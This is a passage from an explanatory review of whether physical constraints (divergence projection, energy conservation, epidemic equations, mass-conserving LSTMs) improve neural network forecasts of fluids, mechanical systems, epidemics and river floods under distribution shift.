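The soft constraint did worse than no constraint, and at step 100 its forecasts also violated the law more than the uncorrected ones did. The penalty's failure to reduce the violation points to a problem with training rather than with the law. The timing of the penalty may have contributed. *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (2026), a study of networks that predict blood flow in the aorta, found that physics penalties worked better as a final stage of fine-tuning than throughout training.

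Flows with walls, inlets and outlets have no such exact projection. The usual substitute leaves the velocities at the edges unchanged, solves for a pressure field, and uses it to move the interior velocities towards zero divergence. Kim took four of these flows from a public benchmark: flow in a cavity, flow in a tube, a breaking dam and flow past a cylinder.

The trouble begins with the true data. The benchmark's simulator and the correction measure divergence in different ways, so the correction finds some even in a perfect answer and changes it. In a rollout, the changed state becomes the next input. A network trained on the original flows has never seen states displaced in this way, so its next forecast is a little worse. The correction then displaces that forecast too, often in a similar direction, and the displacements add up. A step meant to keep the rollout among realistic states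 has itself created a distribution shift. Kim puts this as a bound, which adds a displacement to the earlier formula for rollout error:

error after the next step ≤ L × (error now) + displacement + (network's own new error)

L replaces J and applies to the network and the correction together. The displacement is how far the correction moves the network's forecast when the network starts from a true state.

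To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the network adds 1 unit of error per step and L = 1.05. The error bound is then 33 after 20 steps and 354 after 60. A correction that adds a displacement of 3 per step but lowers L to 1 changes these bounds to 80 and 240, so it raises the bound for the short forecast and lowers it for the long one. If the correction doesn't lower L, it raises both bounds.

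Solving the correction's equations more accurately doesn't help, because they are the wrong equations. On the dam flows, a rough solution changed the true states by about 1% of their energy. A direct solution, accurate to about one part in 100,000, changed them by 4% and left more measured divergence than the rough one. Across 12 settings of the correction, the final rollout error rose closely with how much the correction changed the true states (correlation 0.91), but not with how inaccurate the solution was (−0.39). Twelve settings is a small sample, but the pattern fits the rollout errors in the next table. In each test, Kim used validation data to choose between no correction and several mild or strong ones.

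| Test | No correction | Option chosen on validation data | Direct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, standard split | 0.00024 | no correction | 0.030 |
| Cylinder, standard split | 0.0044 | no correction | 0.24 |
| Dam, new geometry | 0.037 | 0.035 (mild) | 0.052 |
| Cylinder, new geometry | 0.022 | 0.019 (mild) | 0.090 |

On familiar geometries, forecasts were most accurate without any correction, and the strongest correction raised the error at least 50-fold. On new geometries, a mild correction helped slightly, though the gains of 5% and 14% are smaller than the spread between runs. This difference makes sense because the uncorrected dam forecast was about 150 times worse on new geometries, so a correction with the same fixed fault had far more error to remove. This agrees with the rule for wrong totals in the previous section.

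Kim found a similar split in forecasts for real hierarchies, such as regional tourism figures that must add up to a national total. Across five datasets, an exact adjustment was always a safe choice, while a mismatched one ranged from the best method to an extremely poor one.

### Solving the new case's own equations

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) uses all the physics of a flow, not only conservation and zero divergence. Its system, NOVA, starts as a convolutional network trained briefly on simulated examples. The network's last layer forms the forecast as a weighted sum of patterns produced by the earlier layers. For each new case, NOVA replaces that layer's trained weights with newly calculated ones.

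NOVA needs no data from the new case to find the weights. It substitutes the weighted sum into the governing equation, which gives one linear condition on the weights at every grid point. The boundary and starting conditions add more. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights, then finds the weights that come closest to meeting all the conditions. For nonlinear equations, NOVA holds part of each nonlinear term at its last estimate, solves, updates the estimate and solves again. In a rollout, it repeats this process at every time step.

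| System | Training cases | Shift | Error of data-only network | Error of NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reacting, diffusing chemicals | 900 random starting patterns | geometric starting patterns | 0.0081 → 0.79 | 0.0029 → 0.0046 |
| Steady flow through a chip | 45 shapes with 1 to 3 inlets | 4 inlets | 0.21 → 0.51 | 0.044 → 0.095 |
| Nonlinear heat flow | 40 settings with one type of heat source | three other types of source | 0.15 → 0.45 to 0.97 | 0.0030 → 0.0026 to 0.030 |

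In the last two columns, each arrow runs from familiar cases to shifted ones. The contrast was clearest in the chemical system, where the data-only network, a Fourier neural operator, was nearly as good as NOVA on familiar cases. Under the shift, its error grew about a hundredfold, to three times the size of the true field, while NOVA's grew by about 60%. On the chip flows, NOVA was more accurate both before and after the shift, but its error and the data-only network's both roughly doubled.

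Wei and colleagues also searched 200 architectures for one that suits this procedure. In an ablation, they retrained the chosen architecture on data alone for 500 passes. Its error on the shifted chemical patterns was 0.31, compared with 0.0046 with the recalculated last layer. An architecture picked only for its low training loss had an error of 0.39 on data alone and 0.0092 with the recalculation. Under the shift, the choice of architecture changed the error by at most a factor of two, while access to the equation reduced it by a factor of 40 or more.

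NOVA requires the form of the target equation, its coefficients, any source term, the shape of the domain, the boundary conditions and the starting state. In the heat test, the shift was a new heat source, and NOVA could extrapolate because the experimenter gave it that source as an input. A numerical solver needs the same information, so the natural comparison is with a solver run at equal accuracy, but the baselines in the summary of results are all neural networks. A method like this can't be used to forecast a river, because nobody can write down the full equation for how water moves through a hillside.

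### More varied data instead of a constraint

If the equation is unavailable, a modeller can try to widen the training data instead. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SPARK. SPARK trains a network to compress simulated states, together with physical parameters such as viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), into a dictionary of typical states. It then replaces parts of each training example with the nearest dictionary entries and adds these new examples to the training data of a separate forecaster. The physics enters only through the parameter values, and no physical law restricts the output.

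Xu and colleagues trained SPARK and eight rival networks on the Navier–Stokes equations at eight viscosities from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁸, then tested them at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰. SPARK's squared error rose from 0.071 without the shift to 0.077 with it, and the best rival's rose from 0.102 to 0.103. SPARK's error was about 30% lower than the best rival's without the shift and 25% lower with it, so it was more accurate here but not more robust. The shift looks weak, since no rival's error rose by more than about 26%. At viscosities this low, friction probably has little effect on the eddies that the grid can resolve, and the new flows would look much like the old ones.

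SPARK also brings its own forecasting network, which makes it harder to tell how much its augmentation contributes. To test the augmentation more directly, Xu and colleagues added it to three existing forecasters that they had pre-trained on global weather data and then fine-tuned on storm images. With a fifth of the storm data, it cut one forecaster's error from 0.58 to 0.27 and the others' by 12% and 28%. With all the data, it cut the three errors by between 23% and 28%. The paper also reports two different scores for SPARK on the same shifted weather data, 0.034 and 0.040, which is another reason for caution.

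The more ambitious version of this idea is the physics foundation model, a large network pre-trained on simulations of many equations in the hope that it will transfer to new ones. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five such architectures on eight equations. They trained on three combinations of conditions, from slow change with simple starting fields to fast change with complex ones, and tested on a grid of 25 combinations. They varied the speed of change by keeping more or fewer frames of each simulation, so that the system changes less or more between consecutive input frames.

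With balanced training data, the average error was 0.23 of the size of the true field in familiar conditions. It rose to 0.29 for starting fields outside the training range and 0.43 for frame spacings outside it. The wave equation was affected most, with errors at untrained spacings around nine times those in familiar conditions.

Shifting the training mixture towards complex cases changed little. The error for untrained frame spacings fell from 0.436 to 0.424, but the error in familiar conditions fell proportionally more, so the average ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error rose from 4.3 to 5.0. Whether the models became more robust again depends on the meaning of the word. They were slightly more accurate on average, though not in every condition, and less robust by the ratio. The average ratio also overstates the typical loss of accuracy, because a few easy equations with tiny errors in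 familiar conditions dominate it. The median ratio for untrained spacings was only 1.9.

Pre-training and increasing model size were no more reliable. Pre-trained networks did worse than networks of the same size trained from scratch in 15 of the 40 pairs of architecture and equation, and were 2% worse on average. The largest version was the best in 23 of the 40 pairs, but a quarter of the larger models did worse than the smallest. Chu and colleagues conclude that more data and larger models won't be enough without better ways of learning transferable physics.

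The benchmark doesn't include a constrained network, so it doesn't show whether a constraint would have closed the gap. Most of the constraints described so far probably wouldn't close it for the hardest shift, which doubles the time between frames. A wave then travels twice as far from one frame to the next, and a conservation law doesn't constrain that distance. A hybrid model that steps the equation forward in time would only need the new time step.

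### How strong the baselines were

McGreivy and Hakim, who surveyed weak baselines, also repeated ten of the published comparisons with a stronger numerical solver, which beat the neural network in seven. Among the 232 abstracts in their analysis that mentioned experimental results, 220 had only positive results, 12 had both positive and negative results, and none had only negative results. Their critique is about comparisons of neural networks with numerical solvers, mostly on speed, not comparisons of constrained with unconstrained networks. But researchers who test constraints have the same incentives to report positive results, so failed constraints are probably missing from the literature too.

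A strong baseline for testing constraints is an unconstrained network with a good architecture, augmented data and some training over several rollout steps. Huang and Greenberg come close to this, and their gains should be read as moderate because of their augmented baseline. Kim gave the uncorrected and projected networks matched computing budgets. Wei and colleagues also ran an architecture search for their main data-only baseline, though it learned from as few as 40 cases. They took the networks for the chemical system ready-made from an existing benchmark.

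A good choice of architecture can matter as much as a constraint. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, trained networks on at most 100 simulations of each system and tested them on new types of starting fields. A plain U-Net, adapted only to wrap around at the edges of the periodic domain, matched or beat four networks with more elaborate designs, including transformers. It also kept quantities such as mass and energy closer to their true values than the other networks did, with no conservation law imposed. If a constrained transformer beats an unconstrained one on such data, the constraint may only be making up for an unsuitable architecture.

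The choice of test cases can also favour unconstrained models. *GLOBE* (2025), which presents a network with built-in symmetries, argues that tests on familiar conditions reward tricks such as memorising absolute positions, which fail under other conditions. It adds that engineers run a new simulation precisely when a case is unlike any they have analysed before.

### Clean data and exact laws

The physical law holds in all of these simulations because the experimenters built it in. Huang and Greenberg's basin simulator conserves mass to rounding error, so forcing a network to do the same can only remove mistakes. The networks also receive the field at every grid point, without noise or gaps. For some systems, Nguyen and Sandfeld came a little closer to real measurements by giving their networks only one of several fields. They treat simulation as a screening test because they consider a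 method that fails on clean data from known equations unlikely to work on messy data from unknown ones. A method that passes this test may still fail on messy data.

Even in simulation, the law as the correction computed it didn't quite match the data for Kim's dam and cylinder flows. Tests with known equations can also change more than the intended conditions. For the chemical system, Wei and colleagues generated the shifted cases with a different solver from the one used for the training data, so their data-only networks faced a new simulator as well as new starting patterns. The change of solver is unlikely to explain errors as large as those networks made, though.

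Huang and Greenberg also trained their networks on observed ocean currents, where the laws hold only roughly. Wind and friction change the momentum of a patch of sea, and water wells up from below, so the surface flow doesn't have exactly zero divergence. The doubly constrained network still did best. At 12 hours its error was 0.88 and its correlation with the observed eastward current was 0.45, compared with 0.91 and 0.31 for an earlier network with rotation symmetry alone and 1.52 and 0.01 for the unconstrained one. The unconstrained network had no skill after half a day, so the size of the gap between it and the doubly constrained network is weak evidence of what the constraints add to a well-trained model. At five days even the doubly constrained network had an error of 1.10 and a correlation of 0.11.

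## Regime change in simulated systems and epidemics

In most of the flow experiments, the governing equation stayed the same, and the shift came from a new starting field, a new shape or a new source of heat. A regime change alters how the system behaves. For example, an epidemic slows after a government closes schools, or a pendulum loses energy because it starts to rub against its mount. A constraint can help only if it still holds after the change and narrows down what happens next.

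### Behaviour missing from the record

Some systems can settle into more than one long-run pattern. A neuron, for example, can rest at a steady voltage or fire repeatedly. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) defines an attractor as the set of values a system takes in the long run. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. For simplicity, the paper's introduction assumes that every starting state leads to the same attractor. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) doesn't make that assumption. It proves that a network without suitable built-in structure generally can't learn how a system behaves in a basin that its training data don't cover.

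A small example shows why. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³

If x starts positive, it settles at 1, and if it starts negative, it settles at −1. A second system follows the same rule for positive x but changes at the rate x − x³/4 for negative x, where it settles at −2. A record that starts positive stays positive, so it fits both systems perfectly, however long and clean it is.

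Extra structure can distinguish between them. If the modeller knows that the rate has the form ax + bx³ everywhere, the positive record gives a = 1 and b = −1, which also hold for negative x. A symmetry constraint, under which the rate at −x is minus the rate at x, also gives the right answer. But if the true rate is x − x³ + 0.2, which doesn't have this symmetry, the system settles at 1.09 or −0.88, and a symmetric network trained on the positive side predicts −1.09 instead of −0.88.

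Göring and colleagues also prove that if a model misses an attractor, its error is proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. If the basin covers 30% of the possible starting states, a model that gets everything else right still forecasts the wrong long-run behaviour from 30% of them. Test data from the training basin would not reveal this error. Mean squared error is also a poor measure, because in a chaotic system even a perfect model soon drifts away from the true path. Göring and colleagues therefore compare long-run statistics and the type of attractor.

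They mention physics-informed losses as one way to improve generalisation, but point out that these assume prior knowledge of the region to be predicted. In the example, the modeller must know the form of the equation for negative x. This is enough when the system crosses into another basin, because the equation stays the same. If a parameter has also changed, the modeller needs its new value too.

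### Why Hamiltonian networks forecast well

Energy conservation is a popular constraint for mechanical systems. A Hamiltonian network has a single output, an energy H, which it computes from the positions q and momenta p. The equations of classical mechanics then turn the slopes of H into motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

These equations keep the learned energy constant throughout a rollout, apart from small solver errors. Hamiltonian networks forecast simulated pendulums much better than a neural ODE, an unconstrained network that outputs the state's rate of change for a numerical solver to integrate. Researchers have usually attributed this to energy conservation. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by separating the parts of the design. The systems were chains of pendulums and pendulums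 joined by springs, and the test rollouts were 20 times as long as the training ones.

Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs with the same rollout error violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount, and the violation grew steadily with time in both. A Hamiltonian network's learned energy stays constant, but it can differ from the true energy because training fits only its slopes. If a slope is wrong by 0.01 everywhere, the energy is wrong by 1 after a distance of 100.

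Gruver and colleagues then added a penalty that pushes the neural ODE towards the geometric property that defines Hamiltonian systems, under which groups of nearby states never spread out or bunch up overall. The penalty reduced violations of this property but did not really improve long rollouts, even at the best weight.

A much simpler rule accounted for most of the advantage. The separable form of the Hamiltonian network, the usual one for mechanical systems, fixes how velocity follows from momentum, so the network has to learn only how forces change the motion. When Gruver and colleagues gave the neural ODE the equivalent rule

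dq/dt = v

and let it learn only the acceleration, it came close to the Hamiltonian network on many systems. A gap remained for pendulum chains described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the one for the acceleration and so is easier to learn. For spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the gap vanished. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) also suggests that ease of learning matters. Splitting the learned energy of a simulated chain into local parts reduced fine-scale errors faster than a standard Hamiltonian network of the same size did.

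A Hamiltonian network conserves energy, so friction is a regime change for it. Gruver and colleagues found that the plain Hamiltonian network fitted data from damped systems poorly. The neural ODE with the velocity rule did as well as a Hamiltonian network with an extra term for friction, using a fraction of the parameters and computing time. This makes sense because velocity is the rate of change of position with or without friction. But they trained and tested their models on the same type of system, so they did not measure what happens when friction appears only after training.

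### Penalties that improve the physics but not the forecast

*ProtocolMatch* (Wei, Wang and Ling, 2026) tested soft constraints directly, using simulated quantum spins, which behave like a row of tiny magnets driven by a field that varies over time. For two spins, 16 numbers describe the state, each the average result that many repeated measurements would give. Quantum mechanics requires one of these numbers always to equal 1, so that the probabilities add up to 1. It also rules out negative probabilities and any value outside the range from −1 to 1.

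Wei, Wang and Ling added penalties for breaking these rules to the training loss. They scored each model in 32 ways, combining four test sets, forecasts with and without rollout, outputs with and without clipping, and early and late times. The table covers an LSTM penalized when the number that should equal 1 does not.

| Weight of the penalty | Scores with a smaller violation | Scores with a larger forecast error |
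|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| 0.01 | 32 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| 0.1 | 32 of 32 | 21 of 32 |

The penalty nearly always did what it was designed to do, but the forecasts got worse more often than they got better. Little benefit was likely, because the penalty applies only to the number that should equal 1, and the forecast error leaves that number out. The penalty can therefore affect the forecast error only indirectly, through the weights that all the outputs share.

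When Wei, Wang and Ling combined all three penalties, the forecast error rose in all 32 scores, for both the LSTM and a transformer and at every weight. Eight of those scores tested a shift to a faster driving field, with sine-wave frequencies between 1.5 and 2.0, compared with 0.1 to 1.0 in training.

These counts are limited evidence because the 32 scores come from the same trained models on one dataset and aren't independent repetitions. Every model also had the same training time, and computing the penalties used up some of it, so the constrained models might have done better with as many training steps as the others.

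The same faster field also made the models' uncertainty estimates unreliable. Wei, Wang and Ling gave each model an interval around its forecasts, sized to contain 90% of trajectories in full under familiar conditions. The intervals contained 87% to 91% of trajectories on familiar test data, but only 16% to 28% with the faster field. Even a transformer whose intervals were six times as wide as the LSTM's fell from 91% coverage to 27%. All four models in this test were trained without penalties, and the study gives no coverage for any constrained model, so it doesn't show whether a constraint would have preserved coverage.

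### Known equations with a learned correction

Penalties leave the network to do all the forecasting, whereas a hybrid also runs explicit equations. APHYNITY, by Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2021), is a widely used method for training hybrids that add a network's correction to known equations. Take a pendulum whose true acceleration is

−ω² sin(angle) − c × speed

and suppose the modeller knows the gravity term but not the friction term. APHYNITY replaces friction with a network that receives the angle and speed. A numerical solver runs the combined equation from the start of each training trajectory. Training then adjusts both ω and the network to reduce the forecast error, while a penalty keeps the network's output as small as possible. As in the earlier example of the draining store, this gives the right ω only if the missing process doesn't resemble the known one.

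Shortening the string raises ω. The equation still holds, but the hybrid needs the new value. Many hybrids use another network, an encoder, to infer such parameters from the first few seconds of motion. An encoder trained only on long strings, which swing slowly, may get ω wrong for a short one. The hybrid then extrapolates badly even though its equation is right.

Wehenkel and co-authors (2022) proposed a remedy called expert augmentation. The modeller first trains the hybrid and its encoder on the available data, then draws values of ω from a wider range and runs the hybrid with each, without changing the learned friction. This produces artificial trajectories for strings of many lengths, each with a known ω. The modeller then trains the encoder further on these trajectories so that it can recognise short strings. The method requires the learned correction to stay valid at the new values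 of ω. If friction also depends on the length of the string, the artificial trajectories are wrong, and the encoder learns from incorrect data.

Hybrids of this type also assume that the known and unknown parts add together. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) tested this assumption in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*. APHYNITY and a similar additive hybrid were the most accurate methods on a problem where the true function is a sum, but they did only slightly better than an unconstrained network on one where it is a product.

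For example, suppose the truth is x × z and the hybrid is a × x + b + network(x, z). In training, x ranges from 0 to 10 and z ranges independently from 0 to 2. The penalty on the network leads to a = 1, the average of z, and b = 0, so the network has to learn x × (z − 1). For x = 30 and z = 2, the truth is 60. The equation a × x + b gives 30, and if the network levels off at 10, its largest output in training, the forecast is 40. If the truth were x + z instead, the penalty would lead to a = 1 and b = 1, and the network would only have to learn z − 1. The forecast would then be right for any x, as long as the network's output didn't vary with x.

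The tests by Claes and colleagues included real measurements of concrete strength, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the concrete's age. They trained the models on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older samples. APHYNITY did about as badly as an unconstrained network, even though its structure included the logarithm. Its correction network also receives the age as an input, so the correction can distort the logarithmic trend at ages outside the training data. The other hybrid, which fits the equation first and then trains the network on the remaining error, did much better.

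Claes and colleagues propose a soft constraint that doesn't assume a sum. It pulls the network's average response to one input, such as the age of concrete, towards a known shape. When they applied it only at the ages in the training data, the constrained network was about as bad on older concrete as an unconstrained one, and sometimes worse. When they applied it at evenly spaced ages over the full range, the error on older concrete was nearly as low as in familiar conditions. Replacing the logarithm with a square root worked almost as well on the older samples but brought no benefit at familiar ages.

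These comparisons with hybrids are static prediction problems, not forecasts of a changing system. Claes and colleagues also used their constraint to forecast a damped pendulum, with gravity's effect as the known shape. When applied at evenly spaced angles, the constraint gave about the same accuracy with 25 training trajectories as the unconstrained network did with 50. It also gave better forecasts from starting angles beyond 135 degrees, which were missing from the training data. However, this test changed only the starting angle, not the pendulum itself.

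### Epidemics with hidden groups

Epidemics combine regime change with another difficulty, which is that much of the system is invisible. The standard process-based model, SIR, divides a population into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R), as shares that add up to 1:

dS/dt = −β × S × I

dI/dt = β × S × I − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

β is the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. Suppose β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.25, and 98% of people are susceptible, 1% infectious and 1% recovered. Over the next day, 0.49% of the population catches the disease and 0.25% recovers, so the infectious share rises to 1.24%. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to γ/β, which is 50% here, and then die out.

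The SIRS model adds loss of immunity by moving a fraction δ of the recovered (R) back to the susceptible (S) each day. The disease can then return in waves or stay at a constant level. Health agencies usually count only infections, hospital admissions or deaths, so S and R remain hidden.

Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, tried several ways of combining mechanistic models with neural networks. They first trained neural ODEs whose outputs had to be non-negative and add up to 1. Even when trained on data for all three groups (susceptible, infected and recovered), the networks fitted the first fifth of a simulated SIR epidemic almost perfectly but failed to forecast the rest. Keeping the population constant is a weak constraint, like the water budget of a river basin, because it doesn't determine how fast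 people move between the groups.

They then used a much stronger soft constraint, a penalty for breaking the SIR or SIRS equations themselves. It applied over the whole period, including the part to be forecast, and training estimated the rates along with the network. The paper shows the results as plots without error figures:

| Simulated epidemic | All groups observed | Only infections observed |
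|---|---|---|
| SIR | accurate | accurate |
| SIRS | accurate | wrong for the hidden groups and the long forecast |

In an SIR epidemic, people who recover stay recovered. The infection curve and γ therefore determine R, and S is whatever remains. In an SIRS epidemic, S and R also depend on δ, and the early part of the curve contains almost no information about it. In the numerical example, loss of immunity at 1% per day returns 0.01% of the population to S on the next day, and at 2% it returns 0.02%. Infections are growing at 24% a day, and this difference changes the growth rate by about 0.005 percentage points. In the long run, though, the infectious share settles at

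(1 − γ/β) / (1 + γ/δ)

which is 1.9% for the lower δ and 3.7% for the higher one. Two forecasts can thus agree with the equations and with the early data and still differ by a factor of two later. This is the same non-identifiability that affects hybrids, and here a correct law can't remove it because the missing information is in the hidden groups.

### A hybrid that worked on several waves

Su and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which neural networks supply the three rates in the SIRS equations. Given only infection data, it reproduced a simulated SIRS epidemic accurately but failed on real US records of influenza-like illness, which contain several waves. Infection data alone aren't enough to separate the effects of seasons, lost immunity and other influences on the rates.

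Their own design, EpiNode, splits the past infection curve into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. It extends the trend as a straight line, repeats the last seasonal cycle and holds the remainder at its average. Three small neural ODEs, one for each part, process these signals, and another network turns the result into values of β, γ and δ within ranges fixed for the disease. The SIRS equations then produce the forecast. Training uses only the observed infections.

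Su and colleagues compared EpiNode with nine other methods. The table compares its root mean squared error with those of an LSTM, a latent ODE (an unconstrained network that learns continuous dynamics) and a network with a penalty based on the SIRS equations. The SEIRS simulation adds a stage between infection and becoming infectious, which none of these models includes.

| Data | LSTM | Latent ODE | Physics penalty | EpiNode |
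|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, constant rates | 0.0324 | 0.0046 | 0.0345 | 0.0022 |
| SIRS, seasonal rates | 0.1310 | 0.0405 | 0.0247 | 0.0195 |
| SIR | 0.1132 | 0.0326 | 0.0305 | 0.0223 |
| SEIRS | 0.0815 | 0.0111 | 0.0295 | 0.0041 |
| Influenza-like illness, one US region | 0.0224 | 0.0228 | 0.0302 | 0.0093 |

EpiNode had the lowest error on every dataset, including the two simulations that didn't follow its equations. The physics penalty helped less consistently. The model with the penalty had clearly lower error than the latent ODE when the rates were seasonal and slightly lower error on SIR data, but higher error on the other three datasets. On the real records, it was also worse than the LSTM.

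EpiNode's lead is harder to interpret because Su and colleagues tuned EpiNode on each dataset but describe the strongest competing methods as running with default settings. None of their ablations removes the SIRS equations while keeping the split into trend, season and remainder, so much of the gain could come from the split. EpiNode's inferred rates are also unreliable. On the seasonal simulation, it got the direction of change right 67% of the time for transmission, 51% for recovery and 41% for loss of immunity, where guessing would give 50%. It can therefore forecast infections well without having found the true mechanism.

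Repeating the last seasonal cycle also works only if the next season resembles it. EpiNode forecast the peak well in regions with regular seasons. It underestimated the surge in the two regions that came closest to a real regime change, where waves were irregular and the height of the peak changed suddenly.

### London's first COVID-19 wave

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a physics-informed network with a process-based model that uses the same equations, which extend SIR with a stage between infection and infectiousness, deaths, and 16 age groups. The unknown parameters are the delay in reporting deaths and R₀, the average number of people that one case infects when everyone is susceptible (β/γ in SIR).

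Rama and colleagues trained the network once, on simulated epidemics, with a penalty for breaking the equations. For each forecast, they used a statistical search to find the parameter values that best fit the network's output to the data so far. The process-based model ran many random simulations and kept those closest to the data. Each week, both models forecast one to four weeks ahead, first for two simulated epidemics and then for London's recorded deaths from February to July 2020. The scores below are mean absolute errors relative to a baseline that repeats the last known value, so a score above 1 is worse than the baseline. Coverage is the share of observations that fell inside the 90% intervals.

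| Test | Error, network | Error, process-based model | Coverage, network | Coverage, process-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R₀ = 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Simulated, R₀ = 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
| London | 2.53 | 3.58 | 39% | 44% |

On simulated data, both models were far better than the baseline, and the process-based model was the more accurate of the two. This test favoured both models, since the same equations produced the data. In London the process-based model was the less accurate, and both models did much worse than the baseline, which repeats last week's number. The baseline's 90% intervals also contained 79% of the observations, far more than either model's intervals did.

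The likely cause is a regime change that neither model could represent. People changed their behaviour and the government imposed a lockdown, so transmission fell sharply. Each model fitted a single R₀ to the data available so far and used it for the forecast. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so they kept rising after transmission had dropped. During the growth phase and around the peak, both models overestimated deaths, by a factor of about two for forecasts one week ahead and four to seven for forecasts three or four weeks ahead. With an outdated R₀, they gave worse forecasts than a method that used no equation, even though their equations were correct.

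Rama and colleagues suggest that the network may have done better in London because it is flexible enough to depart from the equations. This is doubtful, because they trained it only on simulations of those equations and never retrained it on London's data. Only the two parameters changed from week to week. The two models also used different methods to estimate those parameters and to represent chance, and either difference could explain the gap. The study has no unconstrained network, so we can't tell whether the physics penalty helped.

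When Rama and colleagues fitted the parameters to only the last five weeks of data, the network's errors in London fell by 5% to 16% and its coverage rose from 39% to 62%, while the process-based model's performance hardly changed. Rama and colleagues deliberately left out lockdown dates and data on people's movements, which could have indicated to either model that transmission was falling.

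## River and groundwater records with the largest floods held out

The London study forecast only one wave of one epidemic. River gauges have measured daily flow for decades in hundreds of basins, so researchers can hold many floods out of training and test a model on them. The physics is less certain than in a simulation because rain gauges miss some of the rain and some water leaves a basin underground, unmeasured.

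Researchers usually sort years by the return period of their highest flow. In any given year, a river has a 20% chance of exceeding its 5-year flood and a 1% chance of exceeding its 100-year flood. Researchers train models on the years whose highest flow stayed below some level, often the 5-year flood, and test them on the rest.

### A network that keeps a water account

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, first applied this design to modern river networks. They compared an ordinary LSTM with one whose architecture enforces conservation of mass.

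The memory cells of an ordinary LSTM hold numbers without units. Before they contribute to the forecast, a function squeezes each of them into the range from −1 to 1, which is why the network has a maximum flow it can predict. In the mass-conserving LSTM, each cell holds millimetres of water. Temperature, sunshine and the facts about the basin control where the water goes, but only rain adds any. Each day the network does three things:

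1. The input gate divides the day's rain among the cells, in shares that add up to 1.
2. A table of fractions moves stored water between cells. The fractions for each cell add up to 1, so all the water that leaves one cell arrives in another.
3. The output gate releases a fraction of each cell's water, between 0 and 1. The rest stays for the next day.

Frame and colleagues also set aside one "trash cell" for water that never reaches the gauge, such as evaporation, and excluded its output from the forecast.

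Here is an invented day with 20 mm of rain and two ordinary cells, A and B:

| Step | Cell A | Cell B | Trash cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored yesterday | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| After moving stored water | 27 | 12 | 1 | 40 |
| After adding 20 mm of rain | 37 | 18 | 5 | 60 |
| Fraction released | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Released | 3.7 | 9 | 5 | 17.7 |
| Stored tonight | 33.3 | 9 | 0 | 42.3 |

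The forecast is 3.7 + 9 = 12.7 mm. It could never exceed 60 mm with this much water in the cells, because no cell can release more than it holds. A bigger storm would raise that limit by adding more water. But the network can send any amount of water to the trash cell, so it doesn't have to forecast a huge flood after a huge storm.

### The constraint lowered skill on floods

Frame and colleagues trained both networks on 498 US basins at once, using only years with peaks up to the 5-year flood, and tested them on years between 1996 and 2014 with larger peaks. They compared the networks with two models that don't use neural networks. The Sacramento model is a bucket-type model, which they calibrated separately for each basin on the same training years. The US National Water Model is a detailed process-based model that the government had already calibrated.

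The ordinary LSTM had the lowest average error in flood peaks, except for floods between the 25-year and 100-year levels, where the National Water Model was slightly better. That model had an advantage because its calibration covered 2009 to 2013 and didn't exclude extreme years. The Sacramento model got worse faster than either network as the floods grew. Only 84 basin-years were above the 100-year flood, and a single large storm can account for several of them.

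Adding mass conservation to the LSTM made it slightly worse on most measures, especially in the held-out flood years. Frame and colleagues had expected the constraint to help with storms larger than any in training, because an ordinary LSTM can lose the excess water. The constrained network also has no upper limit on its predictions, but this did not make up for its lower accuracy.

The mass-conserving LSTM still beat the Sacramento model. Both conserve water, so conservation can't explain the difference. Frame and colleagues attribute it to the fixed equations that traditional models use for how water moves between stores, which they say reduce accuracy more than data errors do. Comparing only the standard LSTM with the Sacramento model could have suggested that physical constraints in general were the problem.

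Their explanation for the constraint's failure is that a constraint can only remove functions from the set a network can learn, so it helps only if it makes a good one easier to find. This fits the theory that constraints help by reducing variance when data are scarce. With hundreds of basins in the training set, there is little variance left to remove, and a water budget that holds only roughly for the recorded rain adds some bias. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* also found that enforcing the budget lowers overall skill. The section on noisy, missing and biased data covers how much of this loss comes from the rainfall records.

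The comparison isn't a pure ablation, since the constrained network had different gates and 64 cells instead of 128. The journal has also attached a corrigendum to the paper, so the exact gaps warrant some caution. Conserving mass doesn't always reduce accuracy in ordinary years. In *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built small mass-conserving networks for 513 US basins, one basin at a time, and report performance comparable to LSTMs, though they didn't hold out extreme years.

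### A network that sets the parameters of 16 bucket models

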